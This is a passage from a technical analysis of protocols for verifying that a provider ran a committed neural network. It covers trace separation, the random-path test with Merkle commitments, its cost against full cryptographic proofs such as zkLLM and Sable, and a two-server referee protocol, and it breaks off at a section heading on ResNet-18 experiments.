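Similarity measures such as CKA compare tables of activations with many rows, while a verifier wants to check one query. CKA is meaningless on so little data. With one input, subtracting the average leaves only zeros, and the score is zero divided by zero. With two inputs, it leaves two opposite rows, and the score is always 1, provided the inputs produce different activations in each network. Kornblith and colleagues proved a more general limit for measures that are unaffected by invertible linear transformations, meaning any reversible stretching, rotating or mixing of a layer's activations. Such a measure can't distinguish two layers if each has at least as many neurons as there are inputs and the inputs' activations are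 linearly independent. For a layer of 4,096 neurons, as in Llama-2-7B, it would be informative only after 4,096 queries.

The measures also need every activation in a layer from both models. The verifier sees only a few entries of the provider's trace, and getting $M$'s trace would mean running $M$, which the verifier hoped to avoid.

The test that Anchuri and colleagues designed uses local checks, which compare the provider's activations with $M$'s weights, instead of comparing two traces. This removes the need to run $M$, but the test doesn't directly measure the distance used to define trace separation. Suppose a provider fine-tunes only the first layer of weights. All the later activations may change, so the traces may be far apart almost everywhere. Yet every later neuron passes its local check, because the weights there are still $M$'s and the wrong activations follow correctly from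 earlier wrong ones. Only neurons in the first layer after the input can fail. The random-path test checks one neuron in each layer, so it could still catch this substitute, but a test that picked neurons from anywhere in the network would usually miss it.

### The part that is true by definition

The trace includes the output layer, so different outputs always mean different traces. If the verifier uses Euclidean distance for both, then

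$$\lVert t_M - t_{M'}\rVert^2 = \lVert\text{hidden difference}\rVert^2 + \lVert\text{logit difference}\rVert^2 \ge \lVert\text{logit difference}\rVert^2$$

and trace separation holds with $\delta_{\text{trace}} = \delta_{\text{out}}$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{sep}} = 0$, for all models and all queries. No experiment is necessary.

Much the same is true when the output is the list of next-token probabilities. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) proves that the squared distance between two models' logits is at least twice the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For example, if the divergence on a query is 0.5, the logits are at least 1 apart.

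This kind of separation is of little use to someone who samples the trace, because the whole difference may lie in a handful of entries. Suppose a substitute copies $M$ except for the weights feeding a single output neuron, and on some query the logit for that neuron's token comes out 20 too high. If $M$ gave the token a probability of one in 10,000, the substitute gives it more than 99.99%. The outputs are about as far apart as they can be, but the traces differ in only one entry. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a path that starts from a random output neuron has a one in 32,000 chance of starting from the altered one. The substitute is a real model and this is its real trace, so the provider hasn't forged anything.

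Whether this counts as a failure of trace separation depends on the choice of distance. The Euclidean distance between the traces is 20, so they are far apart, and the test fails to detect the difference. If we use the average difference instead and the trace has a million activations, the distance is only 0.00002, so the traces are close and separation fails. One of the two conditions fails under either measure.

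A provider that wants to save money would have no reason to build this model, which costs as much to run as $M$. But the example shows that the version of trace separation worth testing is one in which the traces differ at enough neurons, and by enough, for a small sample to reveal a mismatch.

### Reordered neurons

Traces can also differ greatly between models that give the same outputs. Suppose two hidden neurons have activations 3 and 0 and feed an output neuron through weights 1 and 2. The output is $3 \times 1 + 0 \times 2 = 3$. If we swap the two hidden neurons, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, the activations become 0 and 3, the outgoing weights become 2 and 1, and the output is still 3. The two networks give the same answer to every query, but their traces differ at both hidden neurons.

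Training from a different random start puts the neurons in a different, arbitrary order, so, as Klabunde and colleagues note, most representational measures give the same score however the neurons are arranged. Local checks depend on the order, because the published commitment ties each of $M$'s weights to a particular position. A reordered copy of $M$ would fail them even though it answers every query correctly. This does no harm, since an honest provider has no reason to reorder the neurons.

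Two independently trained networks will nearly always have very different traces when compared neuron by neuron, even on queries where they agree. A large distance between their traces therefore helps a verifier detect an independently trained substitute, but it is weak evidence that wrong outputs come with different traces.

The harder cases are models made from $M$'s own weights, for instance by fine-tuning or quantisation. They keep $M$'s neuron order, and light fine-tuning may barely change many of their activations. The most informative experiment would take such a model and compare the queries where its output differs from $M$'s with those where it matches.

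### Similar outputs from different activations

Under trace separation, models with different outputs are supposed to have different traces, but models with similar outputs may have different traces too. Reordering is the simplest example, and recent theoretical work has found others that reordering cannot explain.

This theory concerns the last hidden layer, where a language model represents the text so far, $x$, as a vector of activations $f(x)$. Each token $y$ has a vector of output weights, $g(y)$, and its logit is the product $f(x)^\top g(y)$. Earlier work showed that if two such models give exactly the same probabilities for every input, their last-layer vectors are the same up to an invertible linear transformation, under a mild condition on how varied the vectors are. In practice two models never match exactly, so it is more useful to know whether *nearly* equal probabilities imply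 nearly equivalent activations.

*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that they need not, if KL divergence is the measure of closeness. The proof constructs a pair of models:

1. In the first model, each label has its own direction, and each input's vector points closest to the direction of its most likely label.
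2. The second model shuffles the directions among the labels and moves each input's vector along with its label. Both models still favour the same label for every input, but they disagree about which of the unlikely labels comes next.
3. Now make all the label vectors longer. The favoured label's probability approaches 1 in both models, and the disagreement about the others hardly matters any more. The divergence shrinks towards zero while the inputs' vectors stay where they are.

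In a simulation of this construction, increasing the length from 3 to 18 reduced the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation between the two sets of vectors stayed at about 0.001 throughout, where 1 would mean that each set is a linear transformation of the other.

The paper also reports a similar result for two ResNet-18 image classifiers trained on the same ten categories. In one, the vectors for trucks ended up between those for automobiles and ships, and in the other, between those for automobiles and horses. The two networks had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but a canonical correlation of only 0.55. This is weaker evidence than the proof, because the divergence between the two networks was about 1.1, so their probabilities were not close. The last layer also had just two neurons, which limits how many neighbours each category can have in a way that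 a layer of thousands would not.

The 2026 paper shows that the distance between logits is a better guide than KL divergence, because logits still reflect disagreements about very unlikely labels. If two models' logits are close enough on average, their last-layer vectors must be nearly linear transformations of each other. Nielsen and colleagues tested this by training "student" networks to imitate a "teacher". On an artificial dataset, every kind of student was 99.9% accurate, but students trained to minimise KL divergence had a canonical correlation of 0.58 with the teacher, compared with 0.999 for those trained to match its logits. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, the correlations were about 0.52 and 0.77, with accuracies of 48% and 49%.

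This supports the earlier point that a trace check may reject a substitute whose outputs are close to $M$'s. A failed check is therefore evidence that the provider ran something other than $M$, not that the answer was wrong.

None of this proves trace separation, which requires that distant outputs imply distant activations. Nielsen and colleagues mention a bound in that direction, but their distance measure combines the last hidden layer with the output weights. Two models with identical hidden activations and different output weights count as different under this measure, so the bound can't guarantee that any hidden neuron differs. The bound also covers only the end of the network. According to the 2025 paper, extending it to earlier layers would require solving an open problem about intermediate representations.

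### Proving the guarantee

The other condition concerns the test. Anchuri and colleagues call a test $\varepsilon_{\text{tst}}$-*good* for the threshold $\delta_{\text{trace}}$ if it always accepts $M$'s real trace and if, for every model $M$, query $x$ and submitted trace $\tilde t$,

$$\Pr\big[\,\Delta(t_M(x), \tilde t\,) \ge \delta_{\text{trace}} \;\text{ and the test accepts } \tilde t\,\big] \le \varepsilon_{\text{tst}}$$

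The only randomness is in which entries the test looks up. The model, query and trace are fixed, and the bound must hold even for the worst combination of the three.

Their main theorem states that if the models satisfy trace separation and the test is good for the same trace threshold, then the test has other-model soundness with error at most $\varepsilon_{\text{tst}} + \varepsilon_{\text{sep}}$. It can be proved in a few steps:

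1. Draw $M$, $M'$ and $x$, and let the provider submit the real trace of $M'$. The verifier fails if the outputs are far apart and the test accepts.
2. In every such failure, the two traces are either close or far apart.
3. Failures with close traces have probability at most $\varepsilon_{\text{sep}}$, because trace separation limits how often distant outputs occur with close traces. This is true even if the test accepts all of them.
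4. Failures with distant traces have probability at most $\varepsilon_{\text{tst}}$, because a good test accepts any particular distant trace no more often than that. Averaging over many traces can't raise the figure.
5. The total is at most $\varepsilon_{\text{tst}} + \varepsilon_{\text{sep}}$.

With a test error of 0.05 and a separation error of 0.01, the bound is 0.06. In the earlier example of 1,000 queries, 200 had distant outputs, and 8 of those had close traces. If the test accepts all 8 and 5% of the other 192, it makes about 18 mistakes, or 1.8% of all queries, which is well within the 6% bound.

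Anchuri and colleagues sketch a slightly different proof. They assume that the outputs are far apart and conclude that the test rejects with probability at least $(1 - \varepsilon_{\text{sep}})(1 - \varepsilon_{\text{tst}})$, or 94.05% with these numbers. This treats $\varepsilon_{\text{sep}}$ as the failure rate among queries with distant outputs (4% in the example), but their definition counts failures over all queries (0.8%). The theorem is still correct because the argument by addition doesn't need this assumption.

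### A condition stronger than necessary

A more serious problem is that the random-path test doesn't meet the definition of a good test, which must reject *every* distant trace, including those that no model would produce. In the forgery described earlier, only one neuron fails its local check, and in a layer of 4,096 neurons a single path would miss it more than 99.97% of the time. The forged trace can be very far from the real one, so $\varepsilon_{\text{tst}}$ is at least 0.9997. The theorem's upper bound on the soundness error is then also at least 0.9997, which is no useful guarantee.

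The condition is strong enough to imply full soundness. With Euclidean distances, a trace whose output is far from $M$'s output is at least as far from $M$'s trace, however it was produced. A good test would therefore reject it with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon_{\text{tst}}$, without relying on trace separation between models. Anchuri and colleagues write that it isn't clear whether trace separation has any implications for arbitrary attacks. But a test that met their definition with a small error would achieve the full soundness for language models that they leave open.

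Other-model soundness needs much less. The test only has to reject the real traces of substitutes, and only on average:

$$\Pr\big[\,\Delta(t_M(x), t_{M'}(x)) \ge \delta_{\text{trace}} \;\text{ and the test accepts } t_{M'}(x)\,\big] \le \varepsilon_{\text{tst}}$$

The probability is now also over the draw of $M$, $M'$ and $x$. Step 4 of the proof needs only this weaker condition, so the theorem still holds if it replaces the original. A single random path may well satisfy it if the substitutes in $\mathcal{D}'$ have errors at many neurons.

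The weaker condition is also the one that experiments can support. A researcher can draw substitutes and queries, submit the real traces and count how many the test accepts, as Anchuri and colleagues propose for estimating $\varepsilon_{\text{tst}}$. Experiments could never establish the original condition because it covers every possible trace, and the one-neuron forgery already refutes it for a single path. Anchuri and colleagues conclude from their measurements that the random-path test is "acting as a good separation test", which can be true only in the weaker sense.

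Other-model soundness is a probability, so researchers who are already counting accepted traces can estimate it directly, without the theorem, by counting how often the outputs are far apart and the test still accepts. Splitting the error in two still helps explain a failure. If the test missed a difference between the traces, checking more paths should help. If the traces were nearly identical, more of the same checks may achieve little, and the verifier needs a different kind of test.

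Any such estimate applies only to the models and queries used to produce it. Anchuri and colleagues describe trace separation as widely accepted in machine learning, but they acknowledge that no theorem establishes it and suggest that one may be hard to prove. If separation means a difference at many neurons, no theorem can cover all substitutes, because the model with one altered output neuron is a counterexample. A proof would have to assume something about how the provider obtained the substitute, for example that the provider fine-tuned $M$ on a certain kind of data, and then show that this process changes activations throughout the network.

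## The random-path test: procedure, commitments and cost

A substitute's real trace may fail local checks in only one layer, no matter how many of its activations are wrong, as the example of a fine-tuned first layer showed. A verifier who can run only a few checks therefore has to choose carefully which neurons to check.

### Why one random neuron is too few

Anchuri and colleagues reject the simplest test, which is a single local check on one neuron chosen at random from the whole network. In their experiments, the activations of two models differed mainly in late layers, so a check in an early layer would probably pass even when the output was wrong.

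Suppose a network has 32 layers of equal width and a provider has retrained only the last one. Even if every neuron in that layer fails its local check, a neuron picked at random from the network is in that layer only 3% of the time. A verifier that checks 32 randomly picked neurons therefore misses the layer 36% of the time. Checking one neuron in each layer also takes 32 checks but always catches the substitute.

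A single check in the middle of the network also confirms only one piece of arithmetic, and all the numbers in it could come from a query other than the customer's. The input layer is the only part of the trace that the provider can't make up, because the verifier knows what input it sent, so a good test should reach that layer.

### A path back to the input

The random-path test works backwards from the output:

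1. Pick an output neuron at random.
2. Look up its claimed activation, the claimed activations of all the neurons that feed it, and $M$'s weights on those connections.
3. Recompute the activation from the other numbers, and reject the trace if the result doesn't match (apart from rounding error).
4. Pick one of the neurons that feed it at random, and repeat steps 2 and 3 there.
5. Stop after checking a neuron that the input feeds directly. Accept if every check passed.

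The pseudocode in Anchuri and colleagues' paper has an indexing error, so its checks begin one layer below the output. A verifier that followed it literally would accept $M$'s real trace with any output attached. The paper's written description matches the steps above.

For example, suppose a network has inputs $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 2$, and its hidden neurons replace negative sums with zero. The model $M$ computes $h_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $h_2 = x_2 - x_1$, and outputs $h_1 + 2h_2$. The substitute $M'$ is identical except that $h_2 = x_2$.

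| Neuron | Activation in $M$ | Activation in $M'$ | Recomputed from the trace of $M'$ with $M$'s weights | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 3 | 3 | 1 + 2 = 3 | passes |
| $h_2$ | 1 | 2 | 2 − 1 = 1 | fails |
| Output | 5 | 7 | 3 + 2·2 = 7 | passes |

The check at the output passes even though the output is wrong, because both models have the same output weights and 7 follows from 3 and 2. The verifier then moves to $h_1$ or $h_2$ with equal probability. At $h_1$ the check passes and the verifier accepts a wrong answer. At $h_2$ the verifier rejects, because the provider claimed 2 and $M$'s weights give 1. One path catches this swap half the time, whereas checking one neuron picked at random from all three would catch it a third of the time. Seven independent paths would catch it 99.2% of the time.

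The example generalises to any fully connected network, in which every neuron in a layer feeds every neuron in the next. Picking a random parent is then the same as picking a random neuron from the previous layer. If a fraction $f_\ell$ of the neurons in layer $\ell$ fail their local checks, one path catches the substitute with probability

$$1 - \prod_\ell (1 - f_\ell)$$

In the example, half the hidden layer fails and none of the output layer does, so the probability of detection is $1 - 0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$. If 10% of the neurons fail in each of 32 layers, one random path finds a failing neuron 97% of the time, while checking one random neuron finds one only 10% of the time. The test is good at finding errors spread over many neurons or layers, but it is likely to miss one altered neuron in a wide layer.

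The path through $h_1$ is consistent but ends in a wrong output, so Anchuri and colleagues overstate the advantage of a path when they say it ensures "the output is backed by a chain of consistent computation". In a fully connected network, the formula would be the same if the test picked one neuron per layer without following connections, so the benefit comes from visiting every layer. Connections matter more in an image network such as ResNet-18, where only a small patch of one layer feeds each neuron in the next. Neurons at the edge of the image feed fewer later neurons, so random paths reach them less often.

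### Fixing a long list with a short digest

For Llama-2-7B and a short text, a trace contains tens of millions of numbers, and sending them all for every query would be impractical. But if the provider sent only the numbers the verifier asked for, it could invent them to fit the request. A *vector commitment*, which is a short digest of a whole list, prevents this. The provider can later reveal any single entry and prove that it was at that position in the list when the provider made the digest.

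Anchuri and colleagues use a *Merkle tree*, which is built from a hash function. A hash function $H$ turns data of any length into a short string, 32 bytes in the case of SHA-256, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. To commit to four activations $a_1, \dots, a_4$, the provider does the following:

1. It hashes each activation, giving $h_1, \dots, h_4$.
2. It hashes the results in pairs, giving $h_{12} = H(h_1, h_2)$ and $h_{34} = H(h_3, h_4)$.
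3. It hashes those two together. The result, $H(h_{12}, h_{34})$, is the *root*, and the provider sends only this to the verifier.

To open $a_3$, the provider reveals $a_3$, $h_4$ and $h_{12}$. The verifier hashes $a_3$ to get $h_3$, combines that with $h_4$ to get $h_{34}$, combines that with $h_{12}$, and compares the result with the root. A different value for $a_3$ would give a different root unless the provider had found two inputs with the same hash. Each doubling of the list adds one hash to an opening, so opening an entry in a list of 50 million takes 26 hashes, or 832 bytes.

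### The order of the messages

The full protocol uses two commitments, one to $M$'s weights and one to the trace:

1. Before any queries, someone publishes a commitment to $M$'s weights. The protocol assumes that this is honest.
2. For each query, the provider runs the model and sends the output together with a commitment to the trace.
3. The verifier sends a random number, the *challenge*, which determines the path.
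4. The provider opens the weights and activations that the path requires.
5. The verifier checks every opening against the two commitments and then does the local checks.

The verifier must also make two comparisons that the paper's summary of the protocol doesn't list. They must compare the output they received with the output layer in the committed trace, and the query they sent with the input layer. Otherwise the provider could run $M$ honestly on a different, perhaps much shorter, prompt and pass every local check.

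The provider must commit to its trace before it sees the challenge, because a provider that knows the path can put false values where the verifier won't look. In the small network, suppose the provider wants to claim an output of 7 and knows that the verifier will go from the output to $h_2$. It claims the correct value $h_2 = 1$ and invents $h_1 = 5$. The output check passes because $5 + 2 \cdot 1 = 7$, the check at $h_2$ passes because that value is correct, and the verifier never checks $h_1$. If the provider has to commit first, it can't know which hidden neuron the verifier will choose, and the same trace fails half the time.

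### What the commitments preserve

The guarantees defined earlier assume that the tester can look up any entry of a fixed trace and of $M$'s weights. Anchuri and colleagues' Theorem 2 extends them to a verifier who has only commitments. If a test has soundness error $\varepsilon$ with direct access, the protocol has error at most

$$\varepsilon + \text{negl}(\lambda)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the cryptography and $\text{negl}(\lambda)$ is the chance that a provider with realistic computing power breaks the commitment. That chance is too small to matter in practice. The theorem covers other-model soundness, the strong version and full soundness.

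The argument is standard in cryptography. If a provider can't open the same position in two ways, each entry it can open has only one possible value, and an entry it can't open counts as a failed check. Apart from the negligible case, the verifier is then effectively reading from a fixed list. The commitments don't improve the test, though, and one path still misses the swap in the example half the time, no matter how strong the hash function is.

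The paper's definition of other-model soundness for the full protocol needs a small repair. Taken literally, it has the provider use $M'$ in place of $M$ at every step, including the opening of weights. The weights of $M'$ don't match the published commitment, so the verifier would reject immediately, without any local checks. A real provider would instead open the weights of $M$ alongside the trace of $M'$. The proof of the theorem still works if the definition allows this.

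### Rows instead of single numbers

Anchuri and colleagues hash whole rows of activations. Hashing tens of millions of activations one at a time would be slow, and opening the inputs to a single neuron would then take thousands of separate proofs.

A language model processes a text as a table $X$ with one row of activations for each token. A typical layer multiplies the table by a matrix of weights $W$ and applies the fixed function $\phi$ to each entry. To recompute the entry in row $r$ and column $c$ of the result, the verifier needs row $r$ of $X$ and column $c$ of $W$. If each row of $X$ is one leaf of the Merkle tree, a single opening provides all the activations for a local check. For a matrix multiplication, the provider commits only to the input table. For a step that treats each number separately, such as $\phi$, it commits to the output table. The provider doesn't need to commit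 to the products in between because the verifier can recompute the one needed for the check.

The team timed commitments and openings for 192 such tables from Llama-2-7B, each with 64 rows and 4,096 columns. Together, the tables contain about 50 million activations but only 12,288 rows. On an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card, committing to all the tables took 5.8 milliseconds. Each opening took another 0.007 milliseconds on average.

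The opened rows make up most of the proof. One row from each of the 192 tables, at four bytes per number, comes to 3.14 MB, or 1.6 MB after ordinary compression. The hashes add about 0.1 MB. The verifier holds only a commitment to $M$, so the provider must also send the weights for each check. The team estimates that this doubles the total to about 3.4 MB. Verification took 12.44 milliseconds.

These figures leave out parts of the model. Each of Llama-2-7B's 32 blocks contains a layer of 11,008 neurons, and the output layer has 32,000, so a complete trace would include wider tables than those in the benchmark. The formula for a local check also doesn't cover *attention*, the step that combines information from different tokens, because attention multiplies activations by other activations instead of by fixed weights. To check one number in attention, the verifier would need rows from all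 the earlier tokens that the step draws on, so the proof would grow with the length of the text.

The 5.8 milliseconds also don't include running the model. For each pass through the network, an RTX 3090 has to read about 14 GB of weights from memory, which takes roughly 15 milliseconds. Committing adds perhaps a third to the time if the model processes the 64 tokens as a prompt in a single pass, but less than 1% if it generates them one by one, which takes 64 passes.

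Storage may be a bigger burden. The provider has to keep about 200 MB of activations for those 64 tokens until the verifier sends the challenge, and at that rate a text of 4,096 tokens would take about 13 GB. Deleting the trace and running the model again is risky. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) points out that ordinary floating-point results change with the software and with the other requests processed at the same time. Even a tiny difference in one activation would change the hashes, and the provider could no longer open its commitment.

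The proof for a single path is small, but finding a very concentrated error takes many paths. If one neuron is wrong in a layer of 4,096, the verifier needs about 12,300 paths for a 95% chance of checking that neuron. At 3.4 MB each, the proofs would total about 42 GB, three times the size of the model.

### Proofs of the whole computation

The alternative to sampling is a cryptographic proof that covers every step. Many such proofs are SNARKs, which are short and quick to check but take a lot of computation to produce. Anchuri and colleagues estimate that producing one typically takes at least a thousand times as much computation as the original task. They compared their test with zkLLM, a proof system for language models published in 2024. They measured zkLLM's times on their own computer and took the proof size from its paper. Solberg tested a newer proof system, *Sable*, on a larger model,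 Qwen2.5-32B, with 4,096 tokens and a newer graphics card.

| | Random-path test | zkLLM | *Sable* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
| Time to produce the proof | 5.8 ms to commit, plus openings | 388.3 s | 92.5 s |
| Size of the proof | about 3.4 MB | 183 kB | 141 MB |
| Time to verify | 12.44 ms | 2.36 s | 18.8 s |
| Covers every step | no | yes | yes |
| Hides the weights | no | yes | no |

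Committing to the trace was about 67,000 times faster than producing the zkLLM proof, but this ratio probably overstates the advantage because the two times seem to cover different numbers of tokens. Solberg reports that zkLLM took 803 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights and 2,048 tokens. Scaled to seven billion weights, that would be about 430 seconds for 2,048 tokens and under 14 seconds for 64. The 388.3 seconds that Anchuri and colleagues measured therefore looks like the time for roughly 2,048 tokens, while their own tables have 64 rows. Committing to 2,048 rows should take about 186 milliseconds, which would still be about 2,000 times faster than the proof.

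Full proofs have since become much faster. *Sable* is 40 to 64 times as fast as zkLLM per weight and token, though newer hardware accounts for part of the difference. On the same rough scale, it would take about 50 times as long as committing to the trace. Solberg estimates that proving a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents at public prices and takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. Proving every answer from a cheap service would still be too expensive, but an auditor could easily afford occasional checks.

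*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proves complete answers, including every generated token, and hides the weights. It proves about 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and 86 for Gemma 3. Verification takes 1 to 3.7 seconds. With the work divided among several computers, it reached 1,855 tokens per minute.

FlashProve works with a far larger model and also hides the weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it as a way for a provider to commit to a model and then prove that this model produced each response. According to Solberg, FlashProve took 223 seconds to prove 24 requests of 1,024 tokens each on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. The proofs are about 18.8 MB per request. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its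 provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times ordinary inference.

### What a full proof guarantees

The main advantage of a full proof is that an error can't hide by being small or confined to one neuron. Systems such as *Sable* combine all the checks into random sums. In simplified form, the provider has to prove that

$$\sum_j r_j \Big( a_j - \phi\Big(\sum_i w_{ij}\, a_i\Big) \Big) = 0$$

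where $j$ runs over every neuron and the $r_j$ are random multipliers, chosen after the provider has committed to the activations. The bracket is the mismatch at neuron $j$. If every activation is correct, all the brackets are zero and so is the sum. If just one is wrong, the sum is that mismatch times a random number, which is almost never zero. Several errors could cancel out only by an equally unlikely coincidence.

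In the two-layer network, the only mismatch in the trace of $M'$ is at $h_2$, where the provider claims 2 but the correct result is 1. The sum is therefore $r_2$, the multiplier for $h_2$. If the multipliers come from a set of $2^{124}$ values, roughly the number *Sable* uses for most of its random choices, a false trace passes this step with probability $2^{-124}$. The random-path test accepts the trace of $M'$ half the time. Most of the work in a full proof goes into convincing the verifier that the sum is zero without the verifier computing it.

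Solberg calculates an overall soundness error of $2^{-103}$ for *Sable*, or about one in $10^{31}$. This error applies to any trace and any output, so it amounts to full soundness, regardless of trace separation or which substitute the provider chose. A customer can therefore verify one important answer instead of relying on the odds over many queries.

The proof also covers the random draw that picks each token, which other-model soundness leaves out. The customer supplies a random number from which *Sable* derives the seed for choosing tokens, and the proof shows that the provider used this seed and stopped where the rules required. By contrast, Solberg notes that FlashProve doesn't check the random draw, proves only one token per request by default, and would accept a reply that the provider had cut short.

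However, *Sable*'s exactness requires the provider to run a different version of the model. The proof works with whole numbers, so Solberg converted each model to integer arithmetic in which every rounding step has one correct result. For Qwen2.5-32B, the integer version's top token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions in a standard text collection. It scored 81.8% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and the original scored 83.2%. A customer paying for the original model would have to accept the integer version, or the proof would be about a model that the provider doesn't serve. The random-path test can check the original floating-point model, but the verifier then has to decide how large a mismatch still counts as rounding error.

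### Two servers and a referee

Anchuri and colleagues also describe a protocol that always catches a wrong output, without a computationally intensive proof. It asks two servers to run $M$ on the same query and requires at least one to do so honestly. If their outputs match, no further check is needed. If they differ, a *referee* finds the first point at which the servers' traces differ and checks the arithmetic there.

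The servers first list all the activations in an agreed order, so that every neuron comes after the ones that feed it. Each server then commits to a list in which entry $k$ is the pair

$$A_k = \big(a_k,\; H(a_0, \dots, a_{k-1})\big)$$

The hash summarises all the earlier activations, so if two servers have the same pair at some position, their traces match up to that point. The referee can then search by repeated halving:

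1. Both servers open the entry in the middle of the range still in question.
2. If the pairs differ, the first disagreement is there or earlier, so the referee keeps the first half. If they match, it is later, so the referee keeps the second half.
3. The referee repeats this until two neighbouring entries remain, of which the earlier matches and the later doesn't.
4. The servers open the activations and weights that feed the disputed neuron. The referee does one local check and accepts the claim of the server that passes.

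In the small network, an honest server's list is 1, 2, 3, 1, 5 (the two inputs, $h_1$, $h_2$ and the output), and the list of a server running $M'$ is 1, 2, 3, 2, 7. The lists agree on the middle entry, $h_1$, so the referee next compares $h_2$, which lies between $h_1$ and the output, and finds that the lists differ there. Both lists have the same inputs, and $M$'s weights give $h_2 = 2 - 1 = 1$, so the honest server wins.

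Without the hashes, the referee might find two servers that agree at the midpoint by coincidence but disagree earlier. Theorem 3 in the paper guarantees that, when the hashes are used, the referee accepts the correct claim whenever one server is honest. Each round halves the range, so 50 million activations take about 26 rounds. Arbitrum and Optimism, which process transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, use the same method. They accept results by default and run the search only if someone objects.

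Unlike a random path, this search finds a single wrong neuron anywhere in the network. The main drawback is the second server, which roughly doubles the computing for each query the customer wants covered. The customer must also have reason to believe that the two operators aren't colluding. Committing is slower than in the sampling protocol because each hash covers everything before it, so the servers have to work through the list in order and can't process thousands of rows in parallel.

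Rounding is a more serious problem. Two honest servers with different hardware may disagree in the last digit of an early activation. The referee would then stop at that harmless difference and never reach any substitution. Solberg also notes that this family of methods works only if the computation gives identical results wherever it runs.

### Confidentiality

The provider opens the entries unencrypted, so one path through the 192 tables reveals about 790,000 weights, or roughly 0.01% of Llama-2-7B. Different paths reveal different weights, and 10,000 random paths would reveal about 91% of a matrix that feeds 4,096 neurons. Anyone who collected the openings could probably recover the matrix from fewer paths, because the openings often include both the row that enters a layer and the row that leaves it, and enough of these pairs would let them solve for the weights.

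A company with a secret model would gradually reveal its weights by answering audits. This doesn't matter if the weights are already public. *Sable* has the same weakness. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct all the weights.

Anchuri and colleagues suggest a remedy that they have not yet built. Instead of opening the entries, the provider would give a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that the numbers pass the local checks without revealing them. They expect this to take much less work than proving the whole computation because it would cover only one path. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a related design in which the proof checks a sample of the model's matrix multiplications and keeps the weights hidden.

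### Why the verifier has to send the challenge

The protocol also requires the verifier to take part in every check, because the provider must wait for a challenge. Many cryptographic proofs avoid this with the *Fiat–Shamir* method, in which the provider computes the challenge itself by hashing its commitment. The provider can't predict the hash before it has committed, and anyone can check the proof later.

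The Fiat–Shamir method is safe for a full proof but not for the random-path test, where the provider can alter the trace slightly and commit again until it gets a favourable path, as in Lim and Yong's attack on their own scheme. If a path catches a false trace 99.9% of the time, the provider would need about 1,000 attempts to pass, which would take about six seconds at 5.8 milliseconds per commitment. The same attack on *Sable*, which uses the Fiat–Shamir method, would take about $2^{103}$ attempts. Anchuri and colleagues leave a secure non-interactive version of their test as an open problem.

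Checking more paths would make retrying harder when the errors are widespread. If each path catches the trace 99.9% of the time, ten independent paths all miss it only once in $10^{30}$ attempts. But a provider that can adjust the trace between attempts can also try to confine the errors to a few neurons, which ten paths would probably miss.

Because the challenge must be live, a record of a successful check is also convincing only to the verifier who chose the challenge. An outsider can't rule out that the provider knew it in advance. If a check fails and the provider signed its commitment, however, a court or regulator can confirm the failure without trusting the customer who found it. The signature and the openings show that the provider committed to numbers that don't follow from $M$'s weights.

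## Evidence from ResNet-18 image classifiers

How often a random path catches a real substitute depends on how many neurons in the substitute's trace fail their local checks, which only experiments can determine. Anchuri and colleagues started with ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million weights, which is small enough for a researcher to examine every activation. They reported the *separation value* rather than how many paths the test rejected. The separation value can be large even when the test passes, and zero even when it fails.

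### The separation value

Let $a_M^{i-1}$ be the activations in layer $i-1$ when $M$ runs on an image, and let $a_{M'}^{i-1}$ be the same for the substitute. Let $W_M^i$ be $M$'s weights between that layer and the next. The separation value at layer $i$ is

$$\big|\,\phi(a_M^{i-1} W_M^i) - \phi(a_{M'}^{i-1} W_M^i)\,\big|$$

Both terms use $M$'s weights. The first is just $M$'s own activation, $a_M^i$, and the second is what $M$'s weights produce from the substitute's activations. A local check computes the second term too, but compares it with the activation that the provider claims. If the provider submits the real trace of $M'$, the mismatch in the check is

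$$\big|\,a_{M'}^i - \phi(a_{M'}^{i-1} W_M^i)\,\big|$$

So the separation value depends on how the *inputs* to a layer differ between the models, and the local check depends on how the *weights* in that layer differ. In the two-layer network used earlier to explain the random-path test, the two measures disagree at two of the three neurons:

| Neuron | Activation in $M$ | Activation in $M'$ | $M$'s weights applied to the trace of $M'$ | Separation value | Mismatch in the local check |
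|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| $h_2$ | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Output | 5 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 0 |

Every path runs from the output, where the separation value is 2, to a hidden neuron, where it is 0. The average along each path is therefore 1, and every path shows separation. However, the half of the paths that go through $h_1$ pass the test.

The opposite can also happen. Suppose the substitute keeps $M$'s hidden layer but outputs $h_1 + 3h_2 = 6$. Its hidden activations are identical to $M$'s, so the separation value is zero everywhere, including at the output. But every path fails because $M$'s weights give 5 where the provider claims 6.

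At any neuron, the two models' activations differ by at most the separation value plus the mismatch. If the activations clearly differ but the separation value is near zero, the local check must fail. A low separation value can therefore favor the verifier, and a high one doesn't guarantee detection.

Measuring detection requires counting how often the random-path test rejects the real trace of $M'$. Anchuri and colleagues describe a procedure for this, with 50 runs per trace as an example, but give no results from it. They write that they never saw the test fail on models with very different behaviour, but the measurements they cite for this are separation values rather than rejection counts.

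### Three pairs of classifiers

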